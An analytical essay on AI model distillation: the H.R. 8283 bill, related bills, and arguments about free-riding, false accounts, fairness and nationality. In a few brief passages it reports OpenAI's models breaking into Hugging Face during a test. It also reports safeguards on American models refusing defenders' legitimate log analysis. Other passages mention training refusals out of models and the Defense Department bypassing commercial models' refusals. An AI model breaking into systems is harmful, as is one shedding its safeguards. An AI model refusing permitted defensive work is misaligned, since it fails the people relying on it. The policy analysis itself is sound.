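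The bill as introduced would have the State Department identify attackers within 180 days and name them on a public list for up to five years. Officials would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Under a literal reading of the bill, this vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, which would exclude the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. The president could also freeze the property of companies identified for past attacks. This power is optional, and Just Security's author approves, arguing that the threat of sanctions gives Washington something to bargain with.

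Sanctions would also affect American firms. Just Security warns that cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to the listed laboratories. Blocking sanctions would raise difficult questions for businesses that had built products on Chinese open-weight models. Thinking Machines, for example, fine-tuned its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the government blocked Moonshot, Thinking Machines might have to ask whether it could do so again.

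### Criticism of the definition

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to the condition about terms of service. Terms differ between providers, change often and forbid many things that pose little security risk. Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. The table applies each test to five cases.

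| Case | Provider's terms | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | H.R. 8283 | Maldonado's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer buys an approved distillation job from Amazon | Allowed | No | No | No |
| Moonshot trains on GPT-oss-20b | Allowed | No | No | No |
| A French start-up uses its own account to train a rival to Claude | Breach | Probably not | Yes | No |
| An American start-up does the same | Breach | Probably not | No sanctions | No |
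| A Chinese laboratory does the same through thousands of false accounts | Breach | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

All five could train a student in the same way, but the tests give different results depending on who gave permission, how the copier got access and, under H.R. 8283, where the copier is based.

Maldonado's test also has a gap, because it would miss a large company that openly collected hundreds of millions of answers through accounts in its own name. But the provider could see and close those accounts, so it would need government help less.

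Maldonado also objects to how the government would choose names for the public list, since it would probably rely on AI companies' disclosures rather than independently verified evidence. The bill forbids officials to publish a provider's confidential information without its permission, so an accused company might never learn why it was listed. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each name, and explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

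The Defense Department wants AI models without usage rules that limit lawful military work, and it may train models to get around commercial models' refusals. Maldonado considers this entirely different from fraudulent extraction when the government has lawfully obtained the model, but also asks Congress to write the difference into law.

Some advocates blur the distinction further. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts. That definition excludes the 2015 distillation work of Hinton and colleagues.

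### Whether the bill has passed

The published record shows only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, although some accounts say that the full House has passed it. The confusion may come from statements such as the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), which says that the Foreign Affairs Committee "passed" a package containing the bill. A committee vote only sends a bill on towards the full House. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate (2026) dates that vote to 22 April and puts the bill's cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

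In June, Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, though it becomes part of that bill only if it is adopted. The amendment gives the work to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department but keeps the same definition of an attack. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the Act. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

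### Bills on sharing information and setting standards

Providers could find copiers more easily if they compared records, but competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. According to a Just Security article, narrow exchanges, such as lists of fraudulent accounts, would probably be legal, but cautious company lawyers will limit them until regulators issue guidance. A bill of 23 July would let companies share more information about distillation attacks and other security threats, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

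Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would leave the definition to technical experts. Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced it on 22 October, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. Harrigan argues that by copying American companies, rivals can stay six to twelve months behind them for 5 to 10% of the cost.

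NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight developers. That will be difficult if NIST looks only at prompts and training methods, which can be identical in both cases. The bill would limit the standards to attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, although NIST's director could designate other people and organisations.

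## Whether unauthorised distillation is wrong

A legal ruling would not settle whether unauthorised distillation is wrong, because a contract can forbid something harmless and the law can allow something unfair. People who debate the question rely mainly on five arguments. Critics of copying say that it takes away the return on costly research, that copiers lie to get access, and that copies lack safeguards. Critics of the providers say that they trained on other people's work without asking, and that their bans on distillation protect a few large firms from competition.

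### The return on research

The Taipei Times reported OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride". The charge rests on the high cost of developing a leading model. If a rival can get much of the same ability by training on the model's answers, it can sell a similar product for less or give it away. The developer then earns less than it expected and has less reason to pay for the next model.

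The legal scholar Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, contrasts DeepSeek's publicised training cost of about $6 million with the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive put at far more than $100 million. The gap does not measure what DeepSeek saved by copying, because DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research, and computing and training methods improved between the two models.

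Some researchers go further and treat a model's behaviour as property. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) counts "behavior distributions" among a developer's protected assets and says that distillation can infringe them. This is close to the new property right in answers that Sokhansanj warned against.

The most common reply is that all technology develops by imitation. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, which American courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*. Accolade took apart Sega's software to make games for Sega's console, and Connectix studied the PlayStation to write a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer. Copyright did not protect the way the consoles worked. But Accolade and Connectix did the analysis themselves, whereas a distiller uses the teacher model to generate the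 training material. Distillation therefore takes more from the provider than the comparison suggests, although a distiller who pays for the answers does give something in return.

Sokhansanj points out that the providers built on open-source software, published research and their users' conversations. No provider therefore created its model alone, though each still contributed by paying for the computing and doing the training. Guan describes a view based on John Locke's theory of property, in which the people who wrote the training text, the teacher's developer and the student's builder would each earn a share in proportion to their work. Nobody has a method for measuring those shares.

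Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the leading laboratories would do well even if rivals caught up. He imagines three suppliers that can each make ten units of the same product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers buy 25 units at $20 each, the cheapest supplier earns $100 above its running costs, the next earns $50 and the most expensive earns nothing. Thompson thinks the leading laboratories resemble the cheapest supplier, because they have months to cut their running costs before rivals catch up. Kimi K3's output costs $15 per million tokens and OpenAI's Sol's costs $30, but K3 reportedly needs many more tokens per task. If K3 needed twice as many, their output would cost the same per task.

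Thompson's example also shows when copying would do harm. If a copier that could make ten units at a cost of $12 each entered the market, and customers still wanted 25 units, the supplier with costs of $15 would set the price. The cheapest supplier's earnings, which have to pay for its research, would fall from $100 to $50. So the free-riding argument is sound when a copy is a close substitute and cheap to run, but neither side has measured how often that happens.

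In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan suggests a compromise modelled on patents. A company that cloned a model for direct competition would pay royalties for about one to three years and could then use the clone freely. Guan argues that an incentive to innovate should not become a lasting monopoly. But leading models now stay ahead for only months, so a three-year royalty could outlast the commercial value of both the teacher and the student.

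### What the providers did to authors

The laboratories trained their own models on text that other people wrote, mostly without asking. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, finds Anthropic's complaint about copying markedly similar to those that authors, artists and performers have made about AI companies. Henderson and Lemley make the same criticism and note that Meta refused to let Apple collect Facebook posts for AI training. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", although he later testified that his own company had partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

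Laboratories defend their training by saying that a model learns patterns from text, seldom repeats it word for word, and resembles a person who reads widely. In *The Fair Use Paradox*, Willems argues that each of these points also applies to a student model that learns from a teacher's answers. Willems concludes that the better a laboratory defends its own training, the weaker its case against distillation.

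Two of Willems's seven comparisons do not work. Willems compares laboratories' claim that their models do not replace the original articles to the fact that a student does not copy the teacher's weights. But a rival's model can take a provider's customers without copying any weights. Willems also says that distillers use the official API without breaching security, which is not true of campaigns that relied on false accounts.

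A laboratory's inconsistency also cannot make copying its model right. If the laboratory wronged novelists by using their work without paying, a company that copies the model is using that work indirectly, also without paying. The comparison mainly weakens the laboratory's standing to complain, which Guan calls the "clean hands" problem. An author could consistently object to both companies.

The providers' best answer is that an API customer has agreed to conditions, whereas someone reading a public web page usually has not. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which defends strong measures against distillers, concedes that the laboratories may often have broken websites' terms when they collected text. A provider that ignored other companies' terms can't easily argue that distillation is wrong because it breaks the provider's own.

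A laboratory could take a more consistent position on distillation by arguing that anyone may learn from text, provided that they do not get it by fraud or theft. This follows the reasoning in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the judge found that training on books was highly transformative and so a candidate for fair use, an exception to copyright. Anthropic's liability came from how it obtained the books, which included hundreds of thousands of pirated copies. It settled for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work.

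Under that position, the laboratory could still object to false accounts, but it would have to accept training on chatbot answers that users had posted publicly, which is one of the cases Willems raises. Anyone who rejects the laboratories' comparison between AI training and human reading has a similar problem. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the US Copyright Office thinks machine training differs from human learning in its precision, speed and scale. A program that collects millions of Claude's answers differs from a human reader in the same three ways.

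The laboratories also argue that requiring permission for all training data would favour companies in countries with looser copyright rules, a view recorded in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). American builders of open models can make the same argument against bans on distillation, since they lose ground to foreign rivals who ignore the bans. A provider that uses this argument to defend its own training needs to explain why it does not also apply to distillation by these builders.

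### False identities and broken promises

Anthropic's February report accused the Chinese laboratories of fraud as well as distillation. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that fraud is the real wrong and that people should call it "jailbreaking or abuse", because the label "distillation attack" will make a standard research method look criminal. Sokhansanj also wants policy to focus on illegitimate access.

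The reasoning is that a provider may decide whom to serve, and a customer who gives a false name takes that decision away. The customer does this before training any student model, so the student's purpose cannot change it. The tighter identity checks that Anthropic introduced in response also burden honest people.

However, a good enough purpose can sometimes justify deception. Housing campaigners in the United States send testers who pose as renters to find out whether landlords turn people away because of their race. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester who had never meant to rent sue over a false answer about whether apartments were available. Most people accept this deception because it exposes a serious wrong, the landlord would behave differently towards a known tester, and the tester takes nothing of value. None of these reasons applies to a company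 that uses false accounts to build a competing product.

The comparison with testers is also relevant to how far a provider may deceive its customers. A provider may have good reason to lie to a real copier by secretly altering its answers, but customers it wrongly suspects can lose more from this than a landlord loses by answering a tester's questions.

Some copiers do not lie to the provider. They open accounts in their own names, accept the terms and then break them. Guan describes a view on which this is wrong in itself, because people should keep their promises. Accepting standard terms carries less moral weight than making a negotiated promise, since few customers read the terms and none can change them. That may excuse a student, but not a company that has lawyers and plans a product around the answers. Sokhansanj adds that if every breach of terms counted as theft, there would be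 no limit to what a provider could call theft.

### Missing safeguards

Anthropic argues that distilled copies of Claude are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using it to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. If a company then releases a copy's weights, anyone can use the copy and no government can withdraw it. According to ASIS International, the White House memorandum says that distillation also lets foreign actors remove the protections deliberately.

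This argument requires that distillation give the student dangerous abilities it would not otherwise have, and that the student have weaker safeguards than the teacher. Both premises are uncertain. In the experiments described earlier, some students kept the teacher's refusals and others lost them. Just Security, which supports sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign adds. A company that wants a model without safeguards can also take any capable open-weight model and train the refusals out of it.

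Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate whether distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. Researchers could answer some of these questions by training one student model on a closed model's outputs, another on an open-weight model's outputs and a third on neither, then testing all three on dangerous tasks. Sokhansanj would accept stronger measures if such work found a serious risk.

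According to Hansen, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. Stratechery reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, the safeguards on American models blocked their requests because they could not distinguish them from an attacker's. The staff instead analysed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, which is among the companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation. Weaker restrictions helped the defenders in this case, although an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

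Hansen argues that stopping distillation would widen the American lead, giving American companies time to slow down and test their models more thoroughly. Using the lead that way would bring a considerable benefit, but the companies could instead use it to go faster. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Hansen supports, would not require them to slow down.

The safety argument therefore depends on how capable the copy is, what protections it has and who can get it. It applies equally to a model built without copying anyone. A provider that compresses its own model without checking that the result still refuses harmful requests creates the same danger on a smaller scale.

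### Keeping out competitors

Jenkins gives examples of the limits on competition that worried Henderson and Lemley. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its service to develop any competing product. Anthropic has also stopped developers from using its cheaper subscriptions with outside programming tools. Jenkins sees both measures as ways to keep customers inside Anthropic's own products.

Small builders have more reason than large ones to learn from an existing model, because they cannot afford to produce all their training data. If only the largest companies may learn from the public's writing, and nobody may learn from those companies' models, they will tend to keep their lead. Sokhansanj warns that this would concentrate economic power as well as AI capability.

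Thompson wants Congress to declare that collecting data for training is fair use, and to stop providers from banning distillation, at least when American companies do it. He points out that American developers who respect the bans end up learning from Chinese models that may have learned from American ones, so they get the same knowledge later and depend on China for it. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

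Providers can reply that a rival has other ways to compete. It can distil from open-weight models, and Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were largely distilled from Chinese ones. Companies are also not normally obliged to train their competitors. If copying removed the return on research, fewer companies would try to build leading models, and competition would suffer in the long run.

Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that four of its five most-used models in early September were Chinese. Bans on distillation have not stopped the companies behind them from competing. But some leading Chinese developers are accused of breaking the bans, so their success is weak evidence of how rivals would do if everyone obeyed.

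Lambert also says that providers have seldom enforced the terms. If so, the bans mostly hold back companies that are careful about contracts or too prominent to risk a dispute. This is a good objection to the current terms, since they put honest companies at a disadvantage, but it does not justify using false accounts.

### Auditors, security researchers and academics

Some people copy a model to examine it. Companies sell systems that score people for courts, police forces and lenders, and often keep the workings secret. In 2018 Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana, Giles Hooker and Yin Lou published *Distill-and-Compare*, a method for auditing such systems.

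The auditor treats the secret system as a teacher and trains a student model on its scores. The student is transparent, so a person can see how much each fact about someone raises or lowers the score. The auditor then trains a second transparent model on what actually happened to the same people, such as whether they were arrested again, and compares the two models.

Suppose a student model distilled from a secret risk-scoring system adds two points for anyone under 25, while a model trained on real outcomes adds only one. The secret system then probably treats young people as more dangerous than the records justify. The comparison is needed because the student shows only how the system scores people, and a higher score for young people could reflect a real difference in risk. The records can also be biased, since they count arrests rather than offences.

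Tan and colleagues applied the method to four public datasets. One covered COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the others came from New York police stops, the Chicago police and the lender Lending Club. They used published scores and did not query the systems. They also devised a test for missing information, which indicated that the public COMPAS data lacked at least one fact the system used. An auditor's copy can therefore predict a system's scores well without correctly showing how the system produces them.

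An auditor needs a copy to be faithful more than capable, because a copy that corrected the system's mistakes would hide what the auditor is looking for. An attacker who wants to trick the system also needs a faithful copy, so the auditor can reduce the danger by publishing the findings and keeping the copy private. The free-riding argument does not apply, since the auditor does not sell the copy. The company may lose sales if the audit finds discrimination, but it has no fair claim to income that depends on hiding a fault.

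Security researchers copy models, or parts of them, to find out whether others could. Carlini and colleagues met most objections to copying by getting OpenAI's permission, warning other providers before publishing, and deleting what they had extracted. But a rule that allowed such research only with permission would be risky, because a provider could refuse anyone likely to embarrass it.

Academics who publish datasets that contain chatbot answers raise a harder problem. They may use their own names and have no plan to compete, but a company can download the dataset and train a rival model without accepting any terms. The Alpaca team at Stanford responded by disclosing where its data came from and limiting the model to academic research. Such a limit reduces the harm only if other people obey it.

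A model's answers become difficult to trace after a few steps of training. Lambert describes a builder who uses a GPT model to create training examples for a small program, such as olmOCR, that turns PDF files into clean text. The builder then runs a huge number of files through the program and trains a new model on the results. Lambert asks whether this final model is "distilled from GPT", since it learned mostly from the documents, but through a program that GPT helped to train. Guan would require companies to disclose a model's teachers before selling it, which would be easy for the small program and much harder for the final model.

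Guan would also exempt genuine academic, auditing and safety work, as long as nobody used the student model commercially. But Guan would ban distillation by "improper means" completely, and lists "breach" as one of those means. If that includes a breach of terms, an auditor who broke Anthropic's policy would fall under both the exemption and the ban. The ban would make more sense if it covered fraud and evading a block, but not a researcher's openly acknowledged breach of terms.

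Fraudsters could also pose as academics, so a provider could reasonably ask researchers to give their real names and keep the copy private. But an auditor should be able to use an unnamed account when a named one would defeat the test, much as housing testers conceal who they are. An independent body could approve such audits in advance, so the provider would not have to take the auditor's word afterwards.

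### The arguments applied to five cases

The table applies the arguments to five parties that distil a model. The hospital in the table pays a provider to sort 5,000 letters, then trains a small sorting model on the results.

| Case | Return on research | Deception | Safeguards | Consistency and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company compresses its own model | No loss | None | A concern only if the company does not test the student | No complaint from the provider to answer |
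| A hospital trains a letter sorter on answers it paid for | Small loss of later sales | None, though it may break the terms | Negligible | Favour the hospital |
| A university publishes answers as a dataset | Possible loss if a rival uses them | None | Depends on the answers | Favour the university |
| An auditor copies a scoring system | No fair claim | Sometimes, for a good reason | Small if the copy stays private | Little bearing |
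| A rival collects millions of answers through false accounts | Possibly large | Serious | Possibly serious | Favour more competition, but do not excuse the fraud |

The only reason to object to a company compressing its own model is the privacy risk to people in its training data. A rival that uses false accounts to distil a provider's model acts wrongly even if the resulting student model is useless. The evidence about lost income and missing safeguards is uncertain, and it affects how serious the wrong is. The provider's own treatment of authors does not excuse the rival's lies.

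The hospital has done very little wrong. If sorting costs one cent a letter, the provider has earned $50 and will lose the income from later letters, much as a teacher loses a pupil who has learned the subject. If the provider requires approval, the hospital should ask for it. But if the provider refused, it would be using its terms to keep selling a service the customer no longer needs, which is what worries critics of these bans.

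The arguments are more evenly balanced in the university's case. A provider that trained on public web pages has little ground to object when others train on a public dataset. It has a stronger complaint against the researchers, who accepted its terms. The dataset's size also matters, because 5,000 answers collected to study errors are unlikely to replace the teacher, while hundreds of millions might.

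The arguments conflict most in a variation on the last case, in which the rival pays for every answer under its own name. The provider can close the account when it notices. The rival still breaks its promise, and because its copy can replace the original, it may reduce the return on the provider's research while giving customers a cheaper choice. Guan would let the rival do this in return for a royalty, Thompson would let American companies do it freely, and the providers would forbid it. Which of them is right depends mostly on how much future research the copying would prevent, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

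### When only the nationality changes

If an American company and a Chinese company sent the same queries through the same kind of false accounts, their deception would be equally serious. If their student models also sold equally well, the provider would lose the same income to each. The arguments about free-riding, deception and consistency therefore give no reason to judge the companies differently.

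Just Security offers other reasons. American courts can hold an American company to account for breaking the law, while a Chinese laboratory may be out of their reach. It also argues that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces could put copied abilities into weapons and surveillance. These are reasons for a government to respond differently. Conduct is no worse because its victim would find it hard to sue, but that difficulty can justify sanctions where a lawsuit would otherwise be enough.

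The military argument concerns what people do with a model, and some evidence supports it. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, says that military researchers trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Just Security also cites dozens of contracts in which the Chinese armed forces bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Building a weapon from Claude's answers differs from building a translation tool, whatever the researcher's nationality.

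Nationality can be evidence that a model will reach an army, though it is weak evidence in an individual case. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who published their use of o1's answers did much the same as the Alpaca team. Someone who condemns only one of them should be able to point to a difference in what the teams did or planned to do. A Chinese hospital that trained a model to sort letters would do no more harm than an American hospital that did the same, although it would have to evade Anthropic's ban on sales to China to use Claude.

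An argument from national interest also leads to opposite conclusions in the United States and China. Each government can regard its own army's use of a rival's models as defence and the other's as a threat. Maldonado's proposal to protect the Defense Department's work on bypassing models' refusals may be sensible US policy, but it cannot persuade someone in China that the same technique is wrong only when Chinese people use it.

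Sequoia Capital describes Western laboratories lawfully training on Chinese open-weight models that allegedly learned from American ones without permission, which makes nationality even less useful as a moral test. If the original copying was wrong, a Western laboratory that knows about it benefits from the wrong, like a buyer who suspects that goods are stolen. If the Western laboratory has done nothing wrong, because it had a licence and told no lies, a Chinese laboratory that used the same model would be equally innocent.
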